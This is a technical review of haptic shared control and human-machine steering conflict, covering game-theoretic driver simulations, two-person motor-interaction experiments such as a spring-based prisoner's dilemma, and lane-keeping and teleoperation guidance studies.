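Na and Cole (2015), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, simulated opposed objectives. A pedestrian runs into the road ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The car's collision-avoidance system adds its own steering angle to the driver's. The system steers left and the driver steers right, and their target paths are mirror images. The case is plausible because an earlier driving-simulator experiment had recorded people steering against an active steering system in a similar way.

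The simulations cover four ways the parties might respond to each other: each ignores the other, they reach a Nash equilibrium, the driver leads in a Stackelberg game, or both minimise a cost that includes each other's path errors (the Pareto case). If the driver's cost function penalises distance from the target path as heavily as the machine's does, then in every case except the Stackelberg one the car follows the centre line straight towards the pedestrian, much as a blended command can send a car into a tree. In the Pareto case, neither party turns the wheel.

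In the Stackelberg case the car ends up nearer the machine's path, just as the slider came to rest on the follower's side.

The operator and the controller both steer harder at a Nash equilibrium than when they ignore each other, because each adds steering to cancel the other's. Each party's cost function is the same in both cases.

If the driver puts more weight on path error, the car moves closer to the driver's path. If the driver also penalizes error that accumulates over time, the car follows that path, but with larger steering angles. This is partly by design, because Na and Cole chose the controller's weights so that a driver could override it.

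The computed driver is given the car's exact dynamics and, in the three game-theoretic cases, the machine's target path. Few people would know either in the second before a collision. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* later fitted the Nash model to six test drivers in a simulator. The model reproduced the trend of their steering and did better than the classic driver model. But its weights were chosen to fit steering already recorded, which is easier than predicting how a new driver will steer.

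### The price of less conflict

A machine can also reduce conflict by yielding to the driver. *Driver Assisted Lane Keeping with Conflict Management Using Robust Sliding Mode Controller* (Perozzi, Oudainia and colleagues, 2022) adds a conflict term to a lane-keeping controller. The controller acts to keep at zero a weighted sum of the lane error, the rate at which that error changes, the steering rate, and the conflict term, which accumulates the difference T_H − λ_cT_A between the driver's torque and a scaled version of the machine's. The gain k₄ sets the weight of the conflict term.

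The computed driver steers using a near point and a far point on the road. For 40 seconds of the run, it applies only a fifth of its usual torque to represent distraction. In the table, conflict means the largest product of the two torques while they opposed each other.

| k₄ | λ_c | Largest lateral error (m) | Largest conflict (N²m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.219 | 9.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.624 | 5.24 |
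| 0.001 | 1.5 | 1.275 | 5.22 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.389 | 5.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.241 | 8.35 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.889 | 6.58 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.228 | 8.31 |

Adding the conflict term to the controller reduces conflict at every setting but also lets the car stray further. The trade-off varies between settings. With k₄ at 0.001 and λ_c at 1.5, the largest conflict falls by 43 per cent and the error grows by 6 centimetres. Raising k₄ to 0.01 with the same λ_c reduces conflict less, adds 67 centimetres of error, and takes the car past the 1.5-metre limit that Perozzi and colleagues had set.

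The pattern weakens further when the car and driver differ from the model used to design the controller. With parameters off by 5 per cent, the conflict term reduces both average lane error and conflict. At 15 per cent, it slightly improves lane keeping but increases conflict. The original trade-off returns only at 20 per cent. The trade-off may be avoidable with real people. Inui and Ryu (2025) found in *SoftNash* that a moderately softened controller reduced conflict for twelve users with no detectable loss of tracking accuracy.

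The computed driver in the lane-keeping simulation has no preferred path other than the lane, so its conflict with the automated controller comes from how and when the driver steers.

### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the computed operator less predictable but has mostly kept the objectives identical. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues simulate operators that reason to different depths, but they give the operator and the controller the same cost function, which includes the effort of both.

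*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) also uses a single cost, but its operator is unreliable. Only one party at a time controls the simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, so this is strictly traded control. If the machine has not offered to hand over, the human's attempt to take control succeeds only with probability p. Each attempt adds H to the cost, for the attention it demands, whether or not it succeeds. If human control would lower future costs by D, the attempt is worthwhile when pD is at least H. If H is 2, an alert operator with p = 0.5 should try to take control once D reaches 4, while a tired one with p = 0.1 should wait until D reaches 20. On an altitude-holding task, this rule led to a lower cost than leaving either party in charge throughout.

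In *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) treat the case where costs don't quite match as a potential game and apply their method to a car following straight and curved stretches of road.

*Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) simulates a person who doesn't react to the robot. The person follows a moving target to a fixed destination, while the robot has to avoid obstacles and keep its distance. A parameter sets how much the robot relies on the person to help prevent trouble. Over 200 randomised runs per setting, the robot kept its distance better and used less effort when it was set to act as a follower and rely on no help. This result is almost inevitable when the person never gives way. A robot that relied more on the person might have done better with someone who stepped aside.

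### Adaptation, fatigue and refusal

None of these computed operators learns from the machine as a person might. After a few minutes of the wheel jumping at every handover, a driver might grip it harder or wait for the machine's turn to end. Provan and Sohége mention a model in which a person who disagrees with the machine adopts its command with some probability, but they leave such adaptation out of their own model.

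The simulations represent fatigue and distraction as a command of zero, a fifth of the normal torque, or a smaller p. The researcher decides when they begin and how severe they are, but in a real car they may depend on the machine. Wang and colleagues note that people who only supervise automation become bored and distracted and tend to trust it too much. Giving the machine more authority could therefore cause the inattention that machine-dominant blending handles well, and a simulation that fixes the driver's state in advance cannot show this effect.

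The simulations do not model refusal. A real driver who dislikes a lane-keeping system can switch it off and never use it again, but a computed driver keeps steering with the controller however poorly its own objective is met.

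## Experiments with two people on one task

Two people adapt to each other on their own, whereas a simulated operator adapts to its partner only if a researcher programs it to. Researchers study this adaptation by giving each person a motorised handle and having a computer generate the forces on the handles. The experimenter can then set a separate goal for each person, hide it from the other, and control how each one's movements affect the other. The experimenter doesn't control how much each person minds the effort, but the effort is real rather than simulated.

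### A prisoner's dilemma made of springs

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a movement task. In the original puzzle, police question two prisoners separately. If each calls the other innocent, both serve three years. If each calls the other guilty, both serve seven. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the other serves ten. Accusing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other says, so both accusing is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing their answer alone. Each then serves four years more than if they had cooperated.

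In the motor version, two players sat side by side, and each pushed a handle forward until a cursor touched a bar 15 centimetres wide. They could touch it anywhere along its width. One end of the bar meant cooperating and the other meant defecting, though nobody told the players this. A simulated spring resisted each push, and its stiffness took the place of the prison sentence:

K₁ = 3 − 3x₁ + 7x₂

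K₁ is the stiffness of player 1's spring in arbitrary units, and x₁ and x₂ are the players' positions along their bars, from 0 at the cooperating end to 1 at the defecting end. Player 2's formula is the same with the positions swapped. A player who moves from the cooperating end to the defecting end reduces the stiffness of their own spring by 3 units and increases the stiffness of their partner's by 7.

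Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and the ends of the bars could swap meaning between sets. Players could not see each other's hands or feel each other's springs. Eight other people played the same game alone, with a handle in each hand.

Everyone began at chance, with each of the four combinations of cooperating and defecting occurring about a quarter of the time. Over a set, the pairs drifted towards mutual defection, and mutual cooperation fell below chance. The people playing with two hands learned to cooperate with both hands and almost never ended a set with both defecting.

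This follows from the formula. A person holding both handles works against both springs. The springs' combined stiffness is 6 + 4x₁ + 4x₂, which is smallest when both hands cooperate. In a pair, each player can reduce only the −3x₁ part of their own formula.

The pairs did not fully reach the equilibrium. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, reanalysed the data and found that the average position moved from 0.5 to about 0.7 over a set. In the formula, that change raises the average stiffness from 5 to 5.8. Each player was learning to make their own push easier, but together they made both pushes harder than when they chose at random.

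### One objective or two

The comparison keeps the task and the springs the same and changes whether one person works against both springs or two people work against one each. This makes it a good test of how separate objectives affect behavior, but it also changes what the players can feel. The two-handed player feels both springs, while each member of a pair feels only one, so a player who wanted to spare their partner effort could not know how. The result therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to a partner's effort. Braun and colleagues suggest displaying the partner's force and explaining how each player affects it, to see whether cooperation rises.

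In *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, people made larger involuntary corrections when only their partner's target required them, as if they were taking the partner's objective into account. *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making* describes a foraging game that players could follow as it unfolded. Some pairs competed for targets, some shared them, and many fell in between. Several of the more skilled players cooperated more than was best for their own earnings.

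In Braun and colleagues' second game, which required coordination, two players moved a virtual mass whose position was the sum of their handles' displacements. One saw only how far the mass had moved forward and the other only how far it had moved sideways, and the target was equally far in both directions. A spring pulled each handle back to its starting point, so longer movements took more effort. At the Nash equilibrium, where each player acts selfishly, each pulls only along the axis they can see and covers that whole distance alone. As with the slider, both could do better by cooperating. If both pull along the diagonal, each hand travels 29 per cent less far and stores half as much energy in its spring.

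On average, pairs pulled along their own axes, and people with two hands pulled close to the diagonal. Individual results varied a lot, perhaps because the task was harder to learn. (The methods section gives eight pairs and eight individuals, which fits the paper's total of 48 participants, though a figure caption says four of each.)

In both games a player can find the equilibrium without reasoning about the partner. Defecting lowers a player's own spring stiffness whatever the partner does, and pulling along the visible axis moves a player's own cursor with the least effort. So the games are a weak test of whether people anticipate each other, as a driver and a lane-keeping motor would need to do on many roads.

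### Limited precision and learning

A Nash equilibrium depends only on which choice is best, but people also respond to how much better it is. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, tested this with three versions of the spring dilemma. All three had the same equilibrium, but player 1's penalty for deviating from it was high in one version, ordinary in another and low in the third. Player 2's springs followed the same rule in all three.

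Player 1 defected most often when straying was expensive and least often when it was cheap, while player 2's behaviour didn't detectably change. A Nash equilibrium can't explain that shift, but a quantal response equilibrium can. In this model, people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) e^(−βC(x))

p(x) is the probability of choosing position x, C(x) is its expected cost given how the partner behaves, and p₀(x) describes where the person tended to move before learning anything. The precision β says how strongly cost differences affect the choice, and as it grows without limit the prediction becomes the Nash equilibrium. Suppose β is 1 and a person has two options that they were equally likely to try at first. They pick the better one 95 per cent of the time if it saves 3 units of cost, but only 73 per cent of the time if it saves 1.

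The smaller penalty made player 1 cooperate more often while player 2 defected, which benefited player 2 but did not produce mutual cooperation. The model suggests that drivers will respond inconsistently to a machine whose target differs slightly from theirs, because resisting it and giving in leave them about equally well off. They should react much more consistently to a machine that pushes the car far from their line.

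Neither equilibrium explains how people reach it. In the reanalysis of the original dilemma, Lindig-León and colleagues compared computer learners with the human pairs. The best match was Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a running estimate of how good each position is and favours the better ones, with an added penalty for departing from its usual behaviour. A different learner, which shifted its whole pattern of choices in whichever direction improved its results, also converged on the equilibrium, but its choices clustered at the ends of the bar, unlike those of the human players. When they sorted positions into only "cooperate" and "defect", the learners appeared to match people equally well. Agreement with a Nash equilibrium is therefore weak evidence about how the players reached it.

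### Different points on one route

Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, studied a milder disagreement than the dilemma, in which one player's gain is usually the other's loss. Two people moved handles from the same start to the same finish, 10 centimetres away. Each had to pass through a different point, and neither could see the other's point. A virtual spring joined the handles and pulled with 3 newtons when the hands were 2 centimetres apart. Players scored higher for passing close to their own point and for keeping the hands together.

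These objectives can be reconciled. If both players go through both points, the spring stays slack and both get full marks. With the coordinates in the paper, accommodating the partner takes a small detour that lengthens a path made of straight lines from about 11 to 13 centimetres.

Of the fifteen pairs, five could only feel the spring, five also saw an arrow showing its force, and five felt the spring and saw the partner's cursor. All of them settled into stable movements over 120 training trials, and their paths moved closer to the partner's point. Pairs who saw the partner's cursor passed closer to the partner's point than pairs who could only feel the spring. The average force between the hands also fell with practice, but the difference between the groups was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

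The groups also divided the work differently. In a simulated Nash equilibrium, both players pass each point at about the same time, with little force between them. Chackochan and Sanguineti also simulated players who plan as if nobody else were moving, much like the level-0 operator. Each of these players leads at their own point, pulling against the spring, and is dragged by the spring past their partner's point. Pairs who could only feel the spring behaved more like this second simulation, while pairs who could see each other's cursors came closer to the equilibrium. The difference was statistically significant only at the second point on the route, and each group had only five pairs. *CorleoneGame* (2026), a library of game models that includes this task, describes the observed movements as a good fit to a Nash equilibrium. That description is most accurate for the pairs with the most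 information.

The conflicting preferences, as *CorleoneGame* calls them, were the same in all three groups, so the difference in leading and following came from differences in information. Players did not need to know each other's goals. They gave no consistent answer when the experimenters asked them afterwards what their partner had been doing. A simulated learner that only predicted the partner's next movement from earlier trials reproduced the main results.

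### When two routes are equally good

In that experiment, the points lay at different distances along the route, so one order of visiting them was clearly shorter. *Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) instead put one point directly above the other, halfway between start and finish. The game then has two equally good equilibria, and the players have to settle on the same one without talking.

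Many of the 18 pairs never coordinated. In some, both players kept visiting their own point first, then both switched to visiting their partner's first, so their orders never matched. In others, players ignored their partner and put up with the extra force. By the end of training, 7 of the 18 people who could only feel the spring were passing close to their partner's point, compared with 9 of the 18 who also saw the force arrow. That difference is too small to show that the arrow helped.

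### How a worse partner can help

In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) gave both partners the same target. Nine pairs followed a randomly moving dot, each person with their own cursor. In half of the one-minute trials, a virtual elastic band joined the partners' hands. Both partners tracked better when connected, including the better one.

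Takagi and colleagues compared four explanations. If the band merely pulled the hands together, the worse partner would improve but the better one would not. If each person followed whichever hand was nearer the target, or aimed between the target and the partner's hand, both would get worse. Only the fourth model matched the data, in which each person uses the force to estimate where the partner is aiming and combines that estimate with their own view of the target.

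A worse estimate can improve a better one because their errors partly cancel. Suppose one person's estimate of the target is typically off by 2 centimetres and the partner's by 4, and the errors are independent. The best weighted average gives the partner's estimate a weight of 0.2 and is typically off by only 1.8 centimetres. But if the partner is aiming 10 centimetres to one side, the same average is typically off by 2.7 centimetres, so the person would do better to ignore the partner. The experiment didn't test this case, and the model's method for identifying how the partner moves assumes that both people are following the same target.

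In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, a stiffer band between the partners helped the worse one more than a softer band did. The better partner tracked no less accurately with the stiffer band than with the softer one, but had to work harder than when tracking alone.

### From a human partner to a machine

Takagi and colleagues also replaced one partner with a robot that used their model. Twelve people improved with it, whether it tracked better than, as well as or worse than the average person, and their gains were similar to those of people with human partners. This is direct evidence that a machine can take a human partner's place. However, the robot shared the person's target, and its designers had built it to move like a person, so the result is weak evidence about a lane-keeping motor with its own target line.

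Most machines also adapt less than a human partner. In the two-via-point game, both players moved towards each other's point. A machine with fixed software would keep to its own path, and the person would have to make the whole detour or put up with the force. But a fixed machine is easier to predict. In the version with two equally good routes, a machine that always visited its own point first would end the switching back and forth, as long as the person noticed the pattern. Chackochan and Sanguineti cite an earlier game in which players adapted to how willing a computer partner was to cooperate.

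Effort is a bigger difference between a human partner and an automated controller. The springs worked as payoffs because people dislike pushing against them, so both members of a pair had a reason to look for an easier movement. A controller reduces its motor's effort only if an engineer includes a penalty on torque in its objective, and even then the motor doesn't get tired. It can oppose a driver for hours, and the driver is likely to give in first. An experiment with two people would therefore tend to underestimate how long a conflict between a driver and a controller can last.

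The lack of reciprocity may matter less than it seems, because Braun and colleagues' pairs cooperated very little over 800 trials and so had little reciprocity to lose. By contrast, people cooperate almost half the time in pen-and-paper versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and strategies that repay cooperation do well when the game repeats. A machine that never reciprocates would lose those benefits.

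People may also behave differently when they can see their partner. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, asked pairs to return each other's pushes with equal force. Pairs separated by a curtain were as accurate as independent individuals, but pairs who faced each other consistently pushed back too weakly. Most of the motor games hid the partners from each other, so they model work with a machine better than face-to-face experiments would. In a screen-based crossing game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), participants couldn't reliably tell a rule-based opponent from a human one, and they didn't score significantly differently against the two. A driver, however, knows that the other force on the wheel comes from a motor.

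## Driving and teleoperation experiments where the machine follows a different path

The drawbacks of a lane-keeping motor following a different path from the driver's are easier to judge if we first know the benefits of its guidance when both follow the same path.

### Following the same line

In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) had eleven people drive a simulated car along a winding road at 15 miles per hour. The drivers were told to follow the yellow centre line as closely as they could, and a motor steered towards the same line, so the instructions gave the driver and the controller the same objective. The software picked a point on the line 10 metres ahead, calculated the wheel angle needed to reach it, and pulled the wheel towards that angle like a spring. The pull never exceeded 0.82 newton-metres, so drivers could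 easily overpower it.

The objectives of the driver and the motor's software agreed except at thirty orange cylinders on the centre line. The software had no information about the cylinders, so without a driver it would have steered into all of them.

Each person drove with and without the motor under three conditions: with a normal view, with a blank screen that showed the road for one second at the press of a key, and with a second task of identifying which of three loudspeakers had just played a tone. Path error in the table is the root-mean-square distance from the line, excluding the three seconds around each cylinder.

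| Condition | Path error without motor (m) | Path error with motor (m) | Cylinders hit without motor (of 330) | Cylinders hit with motor (of 330) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal view | 0.68 | 0.47 | 2 | 10 |
| One-second glimpses | 1.41 | 0.83 | 6 | 21 |
| Second task | 0.82 | 0.50 | 12 | 15 |

Between cylinders, the motor reduced path error by 30 to 41 per cent, and drivers with the blank screen asked for 29 per cent fewer glimpses of the road. Drivers with the second task responded 18 milliseconds sooner, a small gain on a response that took more than half a second.

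The drivers also hit more cylinders. The rise from 2 to 10 collisions is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 12 to 15 with a second task could easily be. The rise from 6 to 21 with a restricted view is borderline, since it passes one of the paper's two statistical tests and fails the other. Griffiths and Gillespie write in their summary that the extra collisions disappeared when drivers had a restricted view or a second task. That is fair for the second task but hard to reconcile with the rise under a restricted view.

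The motor's pull was too weak to force anyone into a cylinder, although it could have narrowed a tight swerve. A likelier explanation, at least when the view was restricted, is that the drivers looked less. When the motor kept the car on its path, they asked for fewer glimpses and didn't time them for when they were approaching a cylinder.

This conflict was real rather than apparent, even though the motor lacked a sensor. Its software contained no penalty for hitting anything, so a camera that detected the cylinders would have made no difference by itself.

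In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) required the machine's planned path to clear every obstacle the machine detected. Eleven people drove at 10 metres per second past ten obstacles per run, with two hidden from the driver and two others hidden from the machine. When people drove alone, they hit all 66 of the obstacles they couldn't see. When the driver and machine steered together, they hit 3 of the 66 obstacles hidden from the driver, 2 of the 66 hidden from the machine, and 1 of the 198 that both could detect.

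A machine that was wrong about the path did only a little harm in this experiment. Drivers left the centre line about 9.7 metres before an obstacle the machine had missed, compared with 12.1 metres when both driver and machine had detected it, a delay of about a quarter of a second. Two features of the experiment probably limited the harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues told the drivers how many obstacles the machine would miss, so they were on their guard, as someone who had owned a car for six months might not be. The machine also replanned from the wheel's current angle, so once a driver had begun to swerve, it planned a path that continued from the swerve.

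### Fitting the motor to the driver

Away from obstacles, drivers often steer more accurately and make fewer corrections with guidance, but they also apply more torque, even though the system is meant to share the work. Oudshoorn (2017), in *Design of Criticality-Based Haptic Steering Guidance for Human Like Adaptation*, takes the extra torque as a sign of a mismatch between driver and system. Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, suspected that it came from many small conflicts that arose because the usual controller steers the same way for everybody.

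Boink and colleagues used a controller that predicts where the car will be a moment later and steers to correct the error it expects there. They adjusted its parameters to match each driver. The adjusted controllers came closer to the wheel angles the drivers wanted, but the drivers' torque didn't fall by a relevant amount, because differences in timing and lane position remained.

A small difference in timing is enough to produce opposed torques. Suppose a driver turns the wheel by 20 degrees over one second on the way into a bend, and the motor's target angle follows the same movement 0.2 seconds later. Both movements end at the same angle, but for most of the turn the motor's target is 4 degrees behind the driver's hands, so the driver has to steer against the motor's torque. Adjusting how strongly the motor steers doesn't remove this lag or change the path it steers toward.

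### A new path and a new controller at once

Scholtens and colleagues changed the controller's target path from the lane centre to a model of the average driver's path. Sixteen drivers took bends with a 300-metre radius at 24 metres per second, about 86 kilometres per hour, in a lane twice as wide as the car. With the new path, the drivers and the controller applied opposing torques less often and the drivers used much less force, but their ratings didn't change significantly.

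The formulas for the two controllers show what changed besides the path. The older controller's torque was

T = K(D·Δs + P·Δψ)

where Δs is the car's distance from the lane centre, Δψ is the difference between its heading and the road's, and both are predictions for 0.7 seconds ahead. K, D and P are fixed gains. The new controller's torque was

T = K′(D′·Δs + P′·Δψ) + F·δ

Here the errors are measured from the car's current position to the human-like path, and their gains are smaller. The last term is the steady helping torque, called feed-forward. δ is the steering angle the modelled average driver would use at that point on the road, and F converts it into a torque.

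Feed-forward can reduce both of the main measures, opposed torque and driver effort, without bringing the driver's and the motor's target lines any closer. Suppose a left-hand bend takes 1 newton-metre of torque to the left, and the driver prefers a line 20 centimetres inside the motor's. A motor that only corrects errors might push 0.2 newton-metres to the right, so the driver has to supply 1.2 to the left, and the torques are opposed for the whole bend. If feed-forward adds 0.7 newton-metres to the left, the motor's net push is 0.5 to the left and the driver supplies the other 0.5. The torques are no longer opposed and the driver's effort has fallen by more than half, but the two target lines are still 20 centimetres apart.

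Scholtens and colleagues' data give another reason not to credit agreement alone. Right-hand bends produced more conflict than left-hand ones, even though the modelled path matched the drivers' average path more closely there, to within about 4 centimetres compared with 17. The researchers suggest that the error in left-hand bends was in a helpful direction. Drivers entered those bends towards the outside of the lane and then cut across, and the machine's path lay further inside, where they were already heading. This resembles the slider example, in which the best machine had a target beyond the operator's own.

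The older controller also met less opposition in left-hand bends. That fits the explanation, since the lane centre lay inside the drivers' entry line there too. However, other differences between left and right bends, such as how much of the road a driver can see, could explain the result equally well.

The new controller still had a large effect on torque. In right-hand bends, drivers pushed harder with the older controller than with no assistance, but with the new one they pushed 2.8 times less than when unaided. It is a little surprising that they didn't rate the new controller higher. Sixteen people may be too few to detect a modest preference, or drivers may care less about torque than engineers assume.

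### Separating the path from the push

Two later master's theses, also from Delft, vary the path and the feed-forward separately. *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control* (Ghys, 2020) tested one controller with four paths: the lane centre, the driver's own line, the average line of drivers with a similar style, and the average line of a group with a different style. The two groups were drivers who took bends in the most common way and drivers who cut bends efficiently.

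All drivers consistently had less conflict when the motor followed their own line, so agreement about the path matters when the structure of the controller stays the same. But the drivers who adapted their style to the guidance also had little conflict when the motor followed their group's average line. For them, full personalisation may not be worth the effort. Ghys also found that drivers didn't favour the objectively better lines, which needed less steering and kept the car safer.

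Ghys then compared two strengths of feed-forward. The stronger one cut conflict by up to 87 per cent, and drivers rated it consistently higher.

In a complementary experiment, reported in *Haptic steering support*, Huijsing (2022) tested six strengths of feed-forward with one type of human-like path that cut bends moderately. Conflict fell by 70 per cent from the weakest setting to the strongest, and ratings rose with strength. The remaining conflict was mostly at the entry and exit of bends. Huijsing suggests reducing it by adding each driver's habit of moving across the lane before a bend to the path.

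Together, these results suggest that feed-forward produced much of the improvement Scholtens and colleagues measured and that the path produced some of it. The conflict figures need careful interpretation because, as the worked example above shows, feed-forward lowers them almost automatically. That effect can't explain the higher ratings, though, so drivers do seem to like the help.

At Huijsing's strongest setting, drivers used 81 per cent less steering effort than when driving unaided. That reduction is welcome if the machine's path is right. But drivers who steer so little may be slower to take over, which matters if they are also expected to catch the machine's mistakes, and neither a conflict score nor a questionnaire measures this.

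Confirmation from elsewhere would also be useful, because the studies of individual paths described so far come from one university, and several share authors or supervisors. They also took place in simulators, and Roozendaal notes in *Design and real-world evaluation of three types of haptic lane-keeping support systems* that it is unclear how far such results carry over to real roads.

Asking drivers which path they prefer might be simpler than inferring it from recorded steering, though they may not know how they steer through a bend. *Modelling Individual Driver Trajectories to Personalise Haptic Shared Steering Control in Curves* includes a method of classifying paths that would let drivers select the type of guidance they want.

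### Guidance that follows the operator

A path recorded once can go out of date. *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control* (De Jonge, 2012) tested guidance that keeps updating its path in teleoperation, where a person controls a remote device through a handle. Twelve people guided a dot round a course with walls and sharp corners, twenty rounds at a time. They were told to imagine the dot was a nuclear rod inside a power plant, and they had to start again if they touched the walls more than twice.

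A guiding force pulled the handle sideways towards a path, by 1 newton for every centimetre of distance. The path started out as either the centre line of the course or the average of that person's own unguided rounds. In half of the conditions it then stayed fixed. In the other half, the software adjusted it after each round, moving every point that lay at least 2.5 millimetres from where the operator had gone:

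p_new = 0.2x + 0.8p_old

where p is the point on the path and x is the operator's position, projected a tenth of a second ahead. If a point starts 10 millimetres from the line that an operator keeps taking, the first update brings it to 8 millimetres and the second to 6.4. After seven rounds it is about 2 millimetres away, inside the threshold, and stops moving. The threshold prevents the path from chasing the natural variation between rounds. The software also never moved the path within 2.5 millimetres of a wall, so an operator could not teach it to scrape the corners.

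Adaptation lowered the guiding forces whichever path the guidance started from. Starting from the operator's own line made no detectable difference to those forces. When the path stayed fixed, operators made fewer steering corrections with their own line than with the centre line. Neither adaptation nor the choice of starting path affected speed or how often operators hit the walls.

The lower forces are partly due to the method. The force is proportional to the distance between the operator and the path, and the software moves the path towards the operator, so the force has to fall unless the operator keeps moving away. The finding that people didn't keep moving away is still useful, because two parties that each adapt to the other could in principle have drifted round the course without settling.

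A later article, *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control* (De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues, 2016), apparently covers the same experiment. It reports that a fixed individual path reduced conflicts but did not eliminate them, because operators change their preferred path once they have guidance. With a force holding the handle steady, they may go faster or cut a corner differently, so the path recorded when they worked alone no longer matches the one they want.

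With this way of adapting, the operator decides nearly everything about the path except the margin at the walls. That is reasonable when the operator knows the task and repeats it many times. If a driver takes a bend only once, the software has no repeated runs to average.

Gómez Mena (2024), in *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering*, adapted how far ahead the guidance looks, which is more general than adapting a path. Sixteen people drove a simulator in good and poor visibility while the software adjusted its look-ahead time to their steering. The look-ahead time settled at an average of 1.01 seconds in good visibility and 0.46 seconds in poor visibility, presumably because drivers who can't see far have to steer by the road just in front of them.

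The adaptive system led to less effort and conflict than a fixed system designed for poor visibility, and drivers accepted it better. Overall, it ranked below a fixed system designed for good visibility. A system that copies the driver also copies the effects of the driver's poor view of the road. In fog, a machine that has data on the road's path can be more useful if it keeps steering as if the air were clear, even though its steering then matches the driver's less closely. When visibility dropped mid-drive, half the drivers went along with the guidance, and it kept its good-visibility setting.

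### Did the operator's objective change?

Guidance that changes the path people take might also change how much they care about staying on it. Inga, Eitel and colleagues (2018) looked for such a change in *Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization* by fitting a cost function to each of 42 people, once with assistance and once without.

Each person turned a steering wheel to keep a marker on a curve that scrolled down a screen. They did this for four minutes alone and four minutes with a motor that tracked the same curve, in random order. So here, unlike in the driving studies, both parties had the same path. The motor was too weak to follow the curve perfectly by itself. Inga and colleagues assumed that each person was trying to keep

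J = Σ [q(φ − φ_ref)² + u²]

small, where φ is the wheel's angle, φ_ref the angle that would put the marker on the curve, and u the person's torque. As before, q is the weight on error, here relative to effort. (The full version also had a weight on the wheel's speed, but the fit set it to zero for everybody.) They took about fifteen seconds of steering from late in each run and searched for the q that made it most probable, on the assumption that people make low-cost movements more often than high-cost ones.

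The fitted weights differed reliably between the two runs. The statistical test ranks the 42 changes by size and adds up the ranks of those in the less common direction. That sum was 3, when it could have been in the hundreds, so at least 40 of the 42 people changed in the same direction. Random drift between runs would have produced changes in both directions.

Inga and colleagues also plotted one participant's steering in detail. The weight fitted to that person's solo run predicted the wheel's position with assistance quite well, but not the torque. They conclude that engineers who design shared control should fit their model of the operator while the machine is running. That advice is sound whatever caused the difference, but it is harder to say whether people's objectives changed.

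The problem is that the method treats the motor's torque as an outside signal, unaffected by what the person does. The slider from the game-theory examples shows how much this can matter. If the operator and the machine have the same target and the operator's true weight on error stays at 1, an observer who treats the machine's push as fixed will estimate that weight by dividing the operator's push by the remaining error.

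| How the operator treats the machine | Operator's push | Slider's position | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no machine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Takes its push as given | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Expects it to make up for a weaker push | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Ignores it | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 |

The operator's cost function is the same in every row, but the estimate can halve or double depending on what the operator expects the machine to do. In the experiment, the motor did respond to the person, because its software replanned fifty times a second from the wheel's actual position. Anyone who eased off could feel the motor partly compensate, and people had three and a half minutes to notice this before the analysed stretch began.

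Measurement error is another possible cause. The wheel had no torque sensor, so the researchers calculated each person's torque from the wheel's movement, using a model of its inertia, spring and damping. For the assisted run they also had to subtract the motor's torque, which they assumed was the value the software had commanded. If the motor delivered slightly less than that, they would have attributed the whole shortfall to the person, and the estimates for nearly everyone would be off in the same direction.

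None of this shows that objectives stayed the same. People who see a motor keeping the marker near the curve may well decide that precision is no longer their job. If so, Varga would be right to worry about designing a machine around an operator whose weights then shift. But a changed objective and a changed expectation can lead to the same steering, and a model with a single weight attributes both to the objective. A torque sensor on the wheel would remove the measurement problem. To separate expectation from objective, researchers could replay a previously recorded motor torque, which would not respond to the person. Once people had learned that easing off brought no extra help from the motor, a weight that still differed from the solo one would be better evidence that they wanted something different.

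## Experiments that set the machine's objective on purpose

When researchers write the machine's cost function and tell people what to aim for, they know before the experiment where the two objectives agree. Researchers have used this control to give the operator an extra goal and to change how a robot divides the work or weighs safety against time.

### A pendulum with one goal or two

An inverted pendulum is a rod balanced on its lower end, and once it leans, its weight pulls it further over. Babecki (2014), in *Effectiveness of cooperative and competitive shared control*, simulated one and asked people to keep it upright with an Xbox controller while software also acted on it. Random pushes disturbed the rod, and the score was how long it stayed above the horizontal. The software was a proportional-derivative controller, which pushes back harder the further the rod leans and the faster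 it falls.

In the cooperative version, 20 people had the same goal as the software. In the competitive version, 12 people also had to hold the rod inside a wedge-shaped target area, which was not part of the software's objective. Everyone completed each of 26 test conditions three times, in a scrambled order. The software's objective was the same in both versions, so the objectives conflicted only because of what the researchers asked the person to do. "Competitive" is a strong word for this, since the software got no reward for keeping the rod out of the target area.

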